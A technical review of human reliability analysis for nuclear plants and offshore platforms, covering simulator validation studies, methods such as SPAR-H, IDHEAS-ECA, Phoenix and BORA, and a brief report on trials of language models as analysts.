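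The researchers defined 15 human failure events and often set stricter limits than a PRA analyst would. For example, crews had 25 minutes to isolate the damaged generator, whereas an analyst might count a failure only when the generator overfilled. Looser limits would have produced too few failures to study, but because the limits were strict, the observed failure rates are unsuitable for direct use in a risk model.

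Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions. Some used SPAR-H or relatives of THERP. Others used newer methods, such as the American ATHEANA and the French MERMOS, in which the analyst first works out stories of how a crew could go wrong. All the teams received the same definitions, procedures and notes on the crews' training and working habits. They could send questions, and the answers went to all teams, but they could not visit the simulator or interview the crews. The assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results, and the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

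| Task | Crews failing, easy version | Crews failing, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Depressurise the reactor | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 | not tested |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve, indicator reads "open" | not tested | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve, indicator reads "closed" | not tested | 7 of 7 |
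| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within 25 minutes afterwards, after missing the first limit | no crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

Simulator problems cut the usable feedwater runs to ten.

The two relief valve rows differ only in what the indicator showed. Every crew shut off the leak within five minutes when the indicator was correct, and none did when it was wrong. The indicator for the stuck valve at Three Mile Island misled operators in much the same way, although the Halden crews would have seen clearer signs of a leak after the five minutes.

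The bleed and feed task shows how little a count of failures can reveal. Under the procedure, crews had to start bleed and feed when the water level in two steam generators fell below 12%, but two of the three level gauges had stuck above that. Three crews still started in time. Two of them had raised the reactor's pressure, one by starting the emergency injection early and the other by mishandling a different step, and high pressure is another reason to start bleed and feed. The third crew noticed the faulty gauges, but had time to only because it was slow at an earlier task. An experienced instructor gave that crew the lowest mark, 1 out of 5.

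### What the analysts predicted

Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each event, the HEPs typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the tube rupture and ten or slightly more for the loss of feedwater. Taken together, the predictions ranked the hardest tube rupture events in roughly the right order, but many were too low for the hardest events. No method consistently predicted HEPs that were too high or too low. This is awkward for regulators, who often screen events with a simple method on the assumption that it overestimates HEPs.

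One team used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP, and estimated an HEP of 0.025 for the leaking valve that all seven crews missed. If 0.025 were right, the chance of all seven crews failing would be about six in a trillion. The team counted only errors in carrying out the steps because it had assumed that a crew following its emergency procedures had already made the diagnosis.

Two teams used SPAR-H, one from the NRC and one from the Idaho laboratory that developed it. The NRC team treated most events as pure action, which starts from an HEP of 0.001. It counted misleading instruments as "complexity", while the Idaho team counted them as poor ergonomics. With the worst ratings, an event with misleading instruments could get an HEP of 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 as an action with high complexity, or 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 as a diagnosis with poor ergonomics. The NRC team supported its choices with quotations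 from the SPAR-H report, and the assessor agreed that it had followed the guidance. The assessor recommended always including both diagnosis and action, which is also the default in the 2011 guidance by Whaley and colleagues.

The seven crews that started bleed and feed late also provide a small test of dependence. Most teams had used THERP's formulas and expected a crew that missed the first limit to be quite likely to miss the second. None of the seven missed it, though one had only a minute to spare. Under high dependence, the chance of a second failure is at least 1/2, so the chance that all seven crews would recover is at most 1 in 128. Under moderate dependence, the chance of a second failure is at least 1/7, and all seven would recover about one time in three. The result is strong evidence against high dependence in this case, but it does not distinguish moderate dependence from none.

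The plant's condition changed between the two limits. Once the generators were dry, the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which were easier to recognise as a fault. The NRC report therefore advises analysts to consider what new information reaches the crew, and criticises the usual emphasis on whether the same people are working in the same place.

### What a handful of crews can establish

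Suppose the true HEP is *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest HEP that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n for large n

| Runs without a failure | Highest HEP still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
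| 14 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

Fourteen clean runs are therefore nearly useless for checking the HEPs of 0.01 and 0.001 that fill most risk models. A clean record would occur 99% of the time if the HEP were 0.001, 87% of the time if it were 0.01, and 23% of the time if it were 0.1. Confirming 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs. Failures are more informative, because even a small test can show that a low prediction is badly wrong, though it can't show that one is right. If seven crews out of seven fail, for example, the HEP is at least 0.65 at the same level of confidence.

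The Halden researchers used a Bayesian version of this calculation. For the feedwater events, they started with a standard neutral assumption, equivalent to having seen half a failure and half a success, and updated it with the results. Ten runs without a failure then give a mean HEP of 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.045, and a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.17. Two analysts' predictions could differ by a factor of 800 and both fall inside that range.

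For this reason the researchers relied more on a ranking of the events by difficulty, which took account of near misses and visible struggles as well as failures. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement. The Halden staff and the assessors agreed on it after the assessors had reviewed the predictions, although according to the NRC report it rests only on the crews' data. It distinguishes between events with the same number of failures, such as the two tube rupture tasks in which none of the 14 crews failed.

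### Nine teams at an American plant

At Halden only SPAR-H had more than one team of analysts, so nobody could tell how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a second test designed to separate the two. Four crews of five operators from the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, ran three scenarios on the plant's own training simulator. Two teams of analysts used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, and three used a family of methods associated with EPRI.

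These teams had much better access than those at Halden. During a two-day visit they toured the simulator, watched a crew in an unrelated training exercise, and had two interviews of two hours each with different trainers. They also received a package of scenario descriptions and event definitions, and could ask questions afterwards.

All four crews failed at the hardest of the four events, in which the pumps that circulate the reactor's water lost their cooling and seal water. In a scenario that combined a loss of feedwater with a tube rupture, three of the four crews failed at one event and none failed at another. Three crews ran a plain tube rupture, and none failed. With so few runs, the statistical problem is worse than at Halden, since three runs without a failure are compatible with an HEP above one half.

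The comparison between teams does not depend on the number of crews. In *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report that teams using the same method usually produced HEPs within a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Every team recognised the plain tube rupture as the easiest event, yet their HEPs for it varied widely. Liao and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts disagree about what the HEP should be when conditions are good. Many events in a PRA are this simple, and simulator tests on this scale cannot determine their HEPs.

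Some of the agreement was also weaker than it looked, because two teams could reach a similar HEP while one attributed most of the risk to diagnosis and the other to carrying out the actions. The first analysis would lead a plant owner to improve the displays or the diagnosis training, and the second to simplify the steps.

The teams differed partly because the methods left them choices, such as how far to break down a task or whether to allow for someone catching the error. They also drew different conclusions from the interviews. Some analysts largely adopted the trainers' opinions, which sometimes made the predictions worse, and the trainers seemed to disagree more about the complex scenarios. Estimates of how long a crew needs also caused problems, because in time-based methods a few minutes can change the HEP greatly.

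The predictions were closer together than at Halden and seemed to match the crews' performance somewhat better. The plant visits may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in the first study and most knew its results. The American study can't show which of these explains the difference.

### Good stories and poor numbers

In both studies the assessors gave more weight to the analysts' reasoning than to their HEPs, because they could check the reasoning in detail against the crews' behaviour. For example, ten runs could test an analyst's prediction that crews would be too busy restoring the water supply to question the gauges.

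The methods' most common weakness was that they treated diagnosis as finished once the crew had picked the right procedure. The Halden crews kept interpreting the state of the plant throughout, and they moved through the same procedures at different speeds and by different routes, partly because of differences in teamwork. In the hard depressurisation task, one crew held a five-minute meeting about a faulty pump without mentioning the valve they could have used instead, and took 16 and a half minutes to finish, over the 15-minute limit. Most methods assume a typical crew and leave out such differences.

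Teams that used ATHEANA or MERMOS wrote fuller accounts, which often matched what crews did, but their HEPs were not consistently better. These methods rely on expert judgement to turn an account into a probability, and that judgement is hard to trace. With SPAR-H, anyone can check the arithmetic, but the ratings may be poorly justified. The NRC report recommended combining the better parts of several methods, and the NRC and EPRI were already developing such a method, IDHEAS.

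An international group of specialists reached a similar view from the methods' documentation. *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), rates 12 methods, including THERP, SPAR-H and ATHEANA, as high, intermediate or low on 20 attributes, such as the quality of the underlying data and whether different teams get the same answer. The group chose not to add the ratings into a score, partly because a strength in one attribute would then cancel an unrelated weakness in another.

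Most methods got a "low" for consistency between teams, which in this scheme can mean either that a method fails or that nobody has produced evidence. Here it mostly meant a lack of evidence, since practically no method had been thoroughly tested for consistency. The group called the two simulator studies an initial step towards validation. A "high" on organisational factors meant only that a method addressed them in some way. How to measure a safety culture and relate the measurement to error rates remained unresolved.

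### Counting errors in routine training

Special experiments will not supply 3,000 runs of one task, but plants regularly train their crews in simulators. The NRC and the South Texas Project developed the SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization and Debriefing Application) database to record that training. Instructors describe the conditions of each task when they write the exercise, then record how the crew performed during the debriefing. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built a similar system, HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), for Korean training simulators. The institute's researchers have published error rates for types of control room task and estimates of how much PSFs change those rates.

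If the crews at each of ten plants did a certain kind of task 300 times a year, the plants would together collect 3,000 observations a year. But the pooled figures are again averages over well-run and badly run plants. They also tend to describe small steps, such as reading a meter or following an instruction, so an analyst still has to work out how often a missed step goes uncorrected and becomes a human failure event. Simulator data can also be used to teach analysts how conditions affect crews, so that they apply the methods more consistently (Bye, 2018, *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*).

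### One plant's crews, after the upset

The simulator studies could reveal very little about organisational factors. All 14 crews at Halden worked for the same company, with the same procedures and training programme, so these conditions could not explain why some crews failed and others did not. The crews practised bleed and feed only once every six years. The researchers noted this but did not count training as a cause of the failures in the hard version. More frequent practice might have prevented several of the seven failures, but testing this would require crews with a different training schedule.

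Staffing had a similar effect. The Halden crews had three people, fewer than the plant would normally have in an emergency. In the hard feedwater scenario, the operator who would usually watch the water levels also had to do an absent colleague's job, and the NRC report lists this among the reasons why crews missed the faulty gauges. No fully staffed crew ran the scenario, so there is no estimate of the size of this effect.

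Both studies also started at the upset, after somebody had already serviced the pumps or put it off, and the researchers chose which equipment would fail. The Halden study left out maintenance work altogether, and the NRC report warns against using its results for errors made before an upset, which is when most latent errors arise.

A larger study could test some of the organisational multipliers. SPAR-H's rating for poor work processes doubles the HEP for a diagnosis, from 0.01 to 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 runs at each of two plants. Petro-HRA's worst rating for attitudes to safety and management support raises an HEP from 0.01 to 0.5, and a dozen or so runs at each installation would probably be enough to detect that increase. But researchers would have to find an organisation that bad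 and get its managers' permission. Two plants also differ in much besides their management, so a convincing test would need many plants as well as many runs. Even then, it would cover only the organisation's effect on control-room crews. Inspections failed at Davis-Besse, and a company can neglect inspections even if it trains its crews well.

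## Causal methods of human reliability analysis, 1996 to 2026

In both simulator studies, the analysts who described how a crew might go wrong often foresaw what crews did, although their HEPs were no better than other analysts'. Their methods belong to a line of work that began in the 1990s. In THERP and SPAR-H, the analyst starts from an error, such as skipping a step, and adjusts its probability for the conditions. In the causal methods, the analyst starts from the conditions, on the theory that trained people rarely err at random and usually do something that makes sense to them at the time. Tracing an error back to its causes should eventually lead to the people who wrote the procedure or set the shift pattern, but the methods differ a good deal in how far back they go.

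### When the wrong action looks right

The NRC published the first version of ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) in 1996. The analyst looks for contexts, meaning combinations of plant conditions and PSFs, in which a well-trained crew would probably do something unsafe. The HEP is a sum over these contexts:

HEP = Σ_i P(context_i) × P(unsafe action | context_i)

Suppose a valve's indicator is wrong in 1 of every 100 accidents. Crews fail to shut the valve 0.1% of the time when the indicator is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. The human error probability (HEP) is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.01, and about nine tenths of it comes from cases where the indicator is wrong. More practice at shutting valves would hardly lower the HEP, but a more reliable indicator would.

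The formula has no term for the organisation. An analyst can include the organisation by asking why the indicator is wrong, and might conclude that the plant puts off instrument repairs. A change in repair policy would then change the 0.01. This gives the organisation a causal role, but the analyst must identify the link and estimate its strength unaided.

Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human factors, published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. The analyst rates nine "common performance conditions", such as the available time, the procedures, the time of day and the adequacy of the organisation. Each rating improves reliability, reduces it or makes no significant difference. The numbers of improving and reducing conditions then determine the crew's control mode, which describes how far the crew is directing events, and each mode has a range of HEPs:

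| Control mode | How the crew works | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans well ahead | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | Follows a known rule or procedure | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | Reacts to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Acts almost without thought | 0.1 to 1 |

CREAM counts a poor organisation as one of nine conditions, with the same weight as a bad time of day. The organisation's rating changes the human error probability only if it moves the total into another control mode. CREAM does include a little causation, because a poor organisation and poor training together can worsen the rating for teamwork.

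### IDHEAS-ECA: five ways for a task to fail

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single HRA method or guidance on which method to use when. The agency first published its own method in 2020, and the current version is *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). It covers the same uses as SPAR-H, and also work that SPAR-H was hardly designed for, such as connecting a portable pump outdoors after an earthquake.

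The analyst begins by writing the story of the accident, with a timeline, and defining the human failure event. The next step is to pick out the critical tasks, which are those that must all succeed. A task can fail in up to five ways, one for each kind of mental or physical work it may need:

- detection, or noticing the relevant signals
- understanding what they mean
- decisionmaking
- action execution
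- coordination between separate teams, such as the control room and workers outside

For each kind of work that the task needs, the analyst rates 20 PSFs. Five concern the surroundings, three the equipment, five the personnel and seven the task. Three of the seven set the base HEP: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. For understanding, for example, misleading key information has a base HEP of 0.3. The three figures combine as separate chances of failure:

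P_base = 1 − (1 − P_information)(1 − P_familiarity)(1 − P_complexity)

If all three are in good order, the base HEP is 0.0001 for detection and action and 0.001 for the rest. The NRC treats these as the lowest rates that a crew with peer checking and supervision can achieve, so they already reflect a reasonably well-run organisation.

The other 17 factors have weights of 1 or more. The analyst adds up how far each weight w exceeds 1:

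P_failure = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ Re

Re is a credit for noticing and correcting the error. It is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value, and the NRC gives no standard values for it. The formula does not cap the result at 1. For example, a base HEP of 0.03 with a weight of 50 gives 1.5.

The remaining steps combine the ways of failing, over all critical tasks, into P_c, and then add P_t, the probability that the crew does everything right but too slowly:

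P_c = 1 − (1 − P_detection)(1 − P_understanding)(1 − P_decision)(1 − P_action)(1 − P_coordination)

HEP = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Keeping P_t separate improves on SPAR-H, where a difference of a few minutes can change the HEP tenfold. Feeling hurried still counts as a PSF, because people who feel rushed make mistakes even when they have enough time.

### Working one task

One of the NRC's examples is bleed and feed, which the Halden crews also had to carry out. It has one critical task, which the control room crew does alone, so the analysis leaves out coordination between teams.

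| Kind of work | Base HEP | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 (several signals compete for attention) | none | 0.003 |
| Understanding | 0.001 (the floor) | none | 0.001 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.001 (the floor) | 1.2 for emotional stress | 0.0012 |
| Action | 0.001 (many simple steps) | 3 for time pressure | 0.003 |

Together these give a P_c of 0.0082.

For P_t, the analyst needs a distribution for the time available and another for the time required. The NRC's staff put the time available at 18 to 22 minutes, which they took to cover the middle half of cases, and the time required at 8 to 11 minutes, covering the middle 80%. If both are lognormal, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms, then

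P_t = Φ(−(m_available − m_required) ÷ √(s_available² + s_required²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 2.99 and 2.24 and standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.12, this is Φ(−3.9), or about 0.00005. The crew almost certainly has enough time, and the HEP stays at 0.0082.

In the NRC's sensitivity checks, fitting a Weibull curve instead to the same 18 and 22 minutes raises P_t from 0.00005 to 0.0026. Across all the curves the staff tried, and with a milder view of how many steps is "many", the HEP ranges from 0.0055 to 0.012. SPAR-H gives 0.02 for the same event by multiplying a nominal 0.001 for an action by 10 for barely adequate time and by 2 for high stress. The SPAR-H analysis leaves out diagnosis. Including it with the same ratings, as Whaley and colleagues advise, would give about 0.22.

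At Halden, seven of ten crews started bleed and feed too late when two water level gauges had stuck. Rating the key information as misleading raises the IDHEAS-ECA error probability from 0.0082 to 0.31 if the information affects only the crew's understanding, and to 0.55 if it also affects their decision. Both are fairly close to the observed rate of 0.7, although it is easy to choose the right rating after seeing the result.

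### What a badly run plant does to the score

The bleed and feed example assumes that staffing, teamwork, training and work practices are all adequate. The NRC's worksheet even supplies ready-made sentences for recording these assumptions. Changing them one at a time shows how much the organisation can matter in IDHEAS-ECA:

| Condition | Weight | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| All adequate | 1 | 0.0082 |
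| Key staff missing, rated under "staffing" | 1.1 | 0.0088 |
| Too few people, rated under "teamwork and organizational factors" | 2 | 0.014 |
| No peer checking, rated under "staffing" | 1.1 | 0.0088 |
| No peer checking, rated under "work processes" | 10 for detection and action, 1.1 for the rest | 0.044 |
| Crew last practised more than four years ago | 5 for detection, 10 for the rest | 0.046 |
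| Poor prioritising and scheduling of work | 10 for detection and action, 50 for the rest | 0.135 |

The absence of the same colleague can therefore raise the HEP by 7% or multiply it by five, depending on which heading the analyst puts it under. A plant with a hostile work environment or no effective way to report safety concerns also gets a weight of 1.1, and an HEP of 0.0088. Workers and investigators described such problems at Deepwater Horizon and Davis-Besse.

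The 1.1 is a placeholder that the NRC uses where studies show that a condition harms performance but not by how much. Every staffing weight in the method is 1.1. Experiments on a task like this one are unlikely to replace it, because telling 0.0082 from 0.0088 would take several hundred thousand simulator runs at each of two plants. Three experts estimated the largest weight in the method, 50 for poor prioritising, in 2021, and the NRC requires analysts who use it to document its uncertainty. The NRC built most of the other weights from a database of human error studies, and planned to update the method with records from SACADA, the database of simulator training.

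IDHEAS-ECA represents the organisation as a set of further multipliers. It does not link management to the other factors, so if a company cancels simulator sessions, the HEP changes only when an analyst notices the long gap since the last practice and enters it.

### Adding or multiplying

Two weights of 10 combine to 100 when multiplied, as in SPAR-H, but to 19 under the IDHEAS-ECA rule. The NRC paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to assess whether the evidence supports the IDHEAS-ECA rule, and whether the method is right to treat three factors differently from the other 17. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed the older methods and interviewed eight of their developers.

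None of those methods had a comparable division between base factors and modifying ones. The developers had no strong views on whether to add or multiply the factors, and generally called multiplying a convention. The few papers that examined the question directly seemed to favour adding. Most developers also believed that the factors depend on one another, but CREAM is the only reviewed method that allows for this. Baweja and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither supports the NRC's division nor rules it out, and recommended experiments that vary three factors together. The NRC had therefore adopted a formula whose form nobody had properly tested, though the same is true of the formulas it replaces.

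Two factors can depend on each other by occurring together, as overtime and poor training do at a badly run plant, or by each making the other's effect worse. Occurring together matters much less under the adding rule. Suppose two factors are each bad a tenth of the time, with a weight of 10. If they vary independently, the average multiplier is 3.6 with multiplication and 2.8 with addition. If they are always bad at the same time, it is 10.9 with multiplication and still 2.8 with addition. An analyst who adds can therefore ignore the correlation when estimating an average HEP for one task, but not when two tasks appear in the same cut set, because the product of their HEPs depends on how often both are high at once.

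### Phoenix: a network of correlated factors

Researchers at the University of Maryland under Ali Mosleh, who had helped devise the omega factor, tried to model the correlation between performance shaping factors. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, observed that the factors overlap or influence one another in almost every set that HRA methods use, yet few methods allow for this. She used two collections of reactor events, one of them the NRC's, to measure which factors tended to appear together. Her statistical analysis also identified "error contexts", combinations of factors that raise the chance of error by more than their separate effects would suggest. If such combinations are common, adding the separate effects gives HEPs that are too low in the worst situations.

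Groth used the correlations to build a Bayesian network of nine groups of factors. Its structure is better supported than one drawn up by an expert, but the data cover only events that somebody thought worth recording, and factors may cluster differently on ordinary days. Groth's full list of factors has a separate branch for the organisation, which includes the training programme, the programme for fixing known problems, safety culture, staffing and scheduling.

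Phoenix, the complete HRA method that came out of this work, has three layers, which Ekanem (2013) describes in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*. The analyst first draws a crew response tree, an event tree of the points where the crew can leave the path to safety. Fault trees then break each departure down into crew failure modes, of which there are 19, nine in gathering information, seven in deciding and three in acting. In "data discounted", for example, the crew sees a reading and dismisses it. In the third layer, a Bayesian network connects the failure modes to nine groups of factors: displays and controls, procedures, resources, team effectiveness, knowledge and abilities, bias, stress, task load and time constraint.

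A full probability table for one failure mode with nine good-or-bad factors would need 512 entries, the same problem that troubled Embrey's MACHINE. Phoenix avoids it with a formula called the leaky noisy-OR:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − l) × Π (1 − p_i), taken over the factors that are bad

Each bad factor *i* has its own probability p_i of causing the failure, and the leak *l* covers causes outside the model. The model then needs ten numbers instead of 512. With a leak of 0.001, a confusing procedure at 0.05 and high stress at 0.02, the failure probability is 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.070. When the probabilities are small, the result is close to their sum, so the formula cannot represent the error contexts that Groth found.

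Ekanem estimated Phoenix's parameters from other HRA methods (SPAR-H, CREAM and a British method called NARA), German operating experience and expert estimates for American plants. Because some of the parameters come from SPAR-H, agreement between Phoenix and SPAR-H would be weak evidence for either. None of Phoenix's nine main groups is dedicated to the organisation, although Groth's list had a branch for it. Management can affect the result through procedures, resources or team effectiveness, but the analyst has to rate each of these separately.

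### Dependence with a reason

THERP uses five levels of dependence to set how much more likely a second failure becomes after a first, but it does not model the cause of the increase. The NRC issued its guidance on dependence, IDHEAS-DEP, in 2021 and updated it in 2025. Under this guidance, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next task, and then recalculates that task's HEP.

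Suppose the bleed and feed crew has just failed to restore the normal water supply, and the attempt has cut the typical time left from 20 minutes to 12. With the same spreads as before, P_t rises from 0.00005 to 0.10, and the HEP from 0.0082 to 0.11. The new HEP falls between THERP's figures for low dependence (0.058) and moderate dependence (0.15), but here the analyst can attribute the increase to the eight lost minutes. If the earlier failure had used up no time and changed nothing else, the HEP would have stayed at 0.0082, even with the same people in the same room.

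Recalculating in this way suits changes that the first failure causes. A confusing procedure, by contrast, was already confusing before the first failure, which is only evidence of the problem. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, separate these two cases and calculate both with a Bayesian network like the one in Phoenix.

To illustrate the second case, suppose that a procedure has a 0.1 chance of being confusing, and that crews fail a task 5% of the time with a confusing procedure and 0.2% of the time with a clear one. The HEP is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0068. If the crew fails a task under this procedure, the chance that it is confusing rises to 0.005 ÷ 0.0068, or 0.74. The HEP for the next task under the same procedure is then 0.74 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 0.002, or 0.037, more than five times the original figure. If the crew succeeds at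 the first task, the HEP for the next falls slightly, to 0.0066.

The fall in HEP after a success matters in practice because crews often reach a task only after succeeding at the one before. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh applied their method to a plant that has lost all its AC power, where operators must open steam valves by hand, with about 128 turns. The operators reach this task only if they have followed the right procedure. Allowing for dependence lowered the HEP for opening the valves and noticeably changed the probabilities of the final outcomes. The example covers only shared causes, and the calculation for changing conditions, such as rising stress, has not yet been published.

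### Giving the organisation its own place in the network

Errors in two tasks may share a cause further back than a procedure. Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, note that dependence often stems from shared organisational or design factors, which researchers have barely explored. The natural way to represent organisational causes in a Bayesian network is to add the organisation as a variable with arrows to the factors it shapes.

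In the example of the confusing procedure, suppose that a fifth of plants have a weak organisation. At these plants 30% of procedures are confusing, against 5% at strong plants, so the overall probability is still 0.1. The HEP is 0.0164 at a weak plant, 0.0044 at a strong one and 0.0068 on average. Suppose also that a second task uses a different procedure from the same office. If the crew fails the first task, the probability that the organisation is weak rises from 0.2 to 0.48, and the HEP for the second task rises by 50%, from 0.0068 to 0.0102. Unlike a multiplier for work processes, the network can represent this dependence between tasks and estimate the benefit of reform. Turning a weak plant into a strong one cuts its HEP by almost three quarters.

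Mosleh's group, now at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has begun to build such a model for real plants. Cheng, Tabibzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Conceptual Modeling for Organizational Factors Affecting Operational Safety*, observe that models of organisations include little about operating crews, and that HRA includes little about organisations. In what they call a first step, they collected organisational factors from the literature, sorted them into categories, and laid out a network along three dimensions: behaviour, structure and processes.

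The public material thus consists of a list and a diagram, alongside the older Phoenix network, to which the new arrows could be added. It lacks numbers like the 0.3 and the 0.05 in the example, which would show how much more often a weak organisation produces a bad procedure, a tired crew or an untrained one. A fuller account may exist in a report for the NRC, Tabibzadeh, Mosleh and Jafary's *Extending Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Explicit Inclusion of Organizational Factors* (2026), whose subtitle refers to a methodology and its implications for PRA. UCLA listed the report in August 2026 as not available for distribution, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the numbers.

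### Language models as analysts

Causal analysis takes experts a long time, and researchers have begun to try language models for it. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 invent two tube rupture accidents and analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA, without giving it any plant documents. The researchers judged the accidents plausible, but the two IDHEAS-ECA experts who reviewed the analysis found that it left out the accident narrative, the timeline and the task analysis, split the failure events too finely, and mixed in terms from other methods. The model also named dominant failure modes without having calculated any HEPs. This was a single trial with no human analyst for comparison, and newer models are much stronger. Hildebrandt, in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*,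 cites a 2025 system in which several cooperating models with access to structured reference material estimated base HEPs for IDHEAS. He still considers a model without such support unreliable for HRA, and proposes that human analysts review each analysis and use what they find to refine the instructions for the next.

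## Models that join organisations to equipment failure, 2005 to 2026

Most of the causal methods still describe crews responding to an accident. In 2011 several researchers who worked on the review by Adhikari and colleagues repeated the old complaint about this in a critique addressed to managers. They argued that HRA concentrates on low-level tasks that are easy to break into steps, although these are not the main source of systemic errors. They added that HRA covers only errors, whereas managers need to know how all kinds of human behaviour affect a system.

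The manager of an oil platform may have to decide whether to pay for a second check after maintenance, or whether to relax a tight schedule. An error probability for the control room is little help with either decision. Researchers in the 1990s had tried to model how such decisions lead to accidents, and from 2003 researchers in Norway and the United States tried again, with more attention to maintenance and equipment.

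### BORA: grading an oil platform

The Norwegian project Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis (BORA) studied oil and gas leaks on offshore platforms. *Operational risk analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) describes the general method. The analyst starts with an ordinary fault tree and industry average probabilities, then adjusts the probability of each basic event for a few "risk influencing factors", such as time pressure, competence, supervision or the condition of the equipment. These resemble PSFs, but they apply to hardware failures as well as human errors.

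Each factor has a weight, for how much it matters to the event, and a grade, for the state of the platform. The adjusted probability is

P_platform = P_average × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w_nQ_n), where the weights add up to 1

Platform staff and analysts agree on the weights in a workshop. They give the most important factor 10 points and the others 8, 6, 4 or 2, then divide each score by the total. The grades run from A, the best standard in the industry, through C, the average, to F, the worst practice. To convert a grade into a number Q, experts judge the lowest and highest probability that the event could have on any platform. Q is the lowest probability divided by the average probability for an A, 1 for a C, and the highest probability divided by the average probability for an F. Linear interpolation between these points gives Q for the other grades.

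Sklet, Vinnem and Aven (2006), in *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release)*, applied the method to a platform where technicians inspect pipes for corrosion 28 times a year. A technician may leave a valve in the wrong position after an inspection. The industry average probability of this error is 0.003 per inspection, and the experts set limits of 0.001 and 0.009, so a grade of F has a Q of 3 and a grade of D has a Q of 1.67.

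| Influencing factor | Points | Weight | Grade | Weight × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 10 | 0.357 | D | 0.595 |
| Technician's competence | 10 | 0.357 | C | 0.357 |
| Labels and displays | 2 | 0.071 | D | 0.119 |
| Complexity of the process | 2 | 0.071 | C | 0.071 |
| Access to the valve | 2 | 0.071 | C | 0.071 |
| Work permit | 2 | 0.071 | C | 0.071 |
| Total | 28 | 1 | | 1.29 |

The platform's probability is 0.003 × 1.29 = 0.0039. Time pressure also makes the technicians' check of their own work less reliable, so the chance that they miss the valve rises from 0.34 to 0.38. Together the changes raise the expected frequency of a leak by 46%, from 0.028 to 0.041 a year, or from once in 35 years to once in 24.

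The effect is larger when more barriers share a weakness. A badly fitted flange leaks only if the mechanic, a second person and a pressure test all miss it. On this platform, bad fitting was 27% more likely than average, and the three checks were 10%, 36% and 66% more likely to fail. Together, these increases more than triple the estimated leak frequency, from 0.0012 to 0.0038 a year. Time pressure, graded D, affects all four probabilities. BORA therefore represents a shared organisational cause without a separate formula for dependence, as long as the analyst gives each factor the same grade throughout.

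Because the adjustment is a weighted average, the result stays between the experts' limits and never exceeds 1, whereas a SPAR-H product can. However, a good grade can partly offset a bad one. If time pressure had an F and competence an A, the valve's multiplier would be 1.52, about half of the 3 that would apply if every factor had an F. Using the formula means assuming that a competent technician makes up for a frantic schedule in this way, and that needs to be tested with data.

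The limits set by the experts affect the result even more. Haugen and colleagues worked through the same valve example with the same grades and the same industry average of 0.028 leaks a year, but got 0.084, twice the earlier figure, probably because they converted the grades differently. When the limits are ten times the average and a tenth of it, the straight-line rule gives grade D a Q of 4, but the project used 2.5 when it scored a platform by expert judgement. The valve's multiplier would be 2.29 with a Q of 4 and 1.64 with a Q of 2.5, compared with 1.29 in the earlier calculation.

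Comparisons between options depend less on the conversion, so a manager can use them without trusting the absolute leak frequencies. In the 2007 version, a second person's check cuts the leak frequency on this platform from 0.084 to 0.027, a factor of about three. With industry averages, it cuts the frequency from 0.028 to 0.0056, a factor of five. The proportional reduction is smaller on this platform because the pressures that make the technician careless also affect the checker.

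### Where the grades came from

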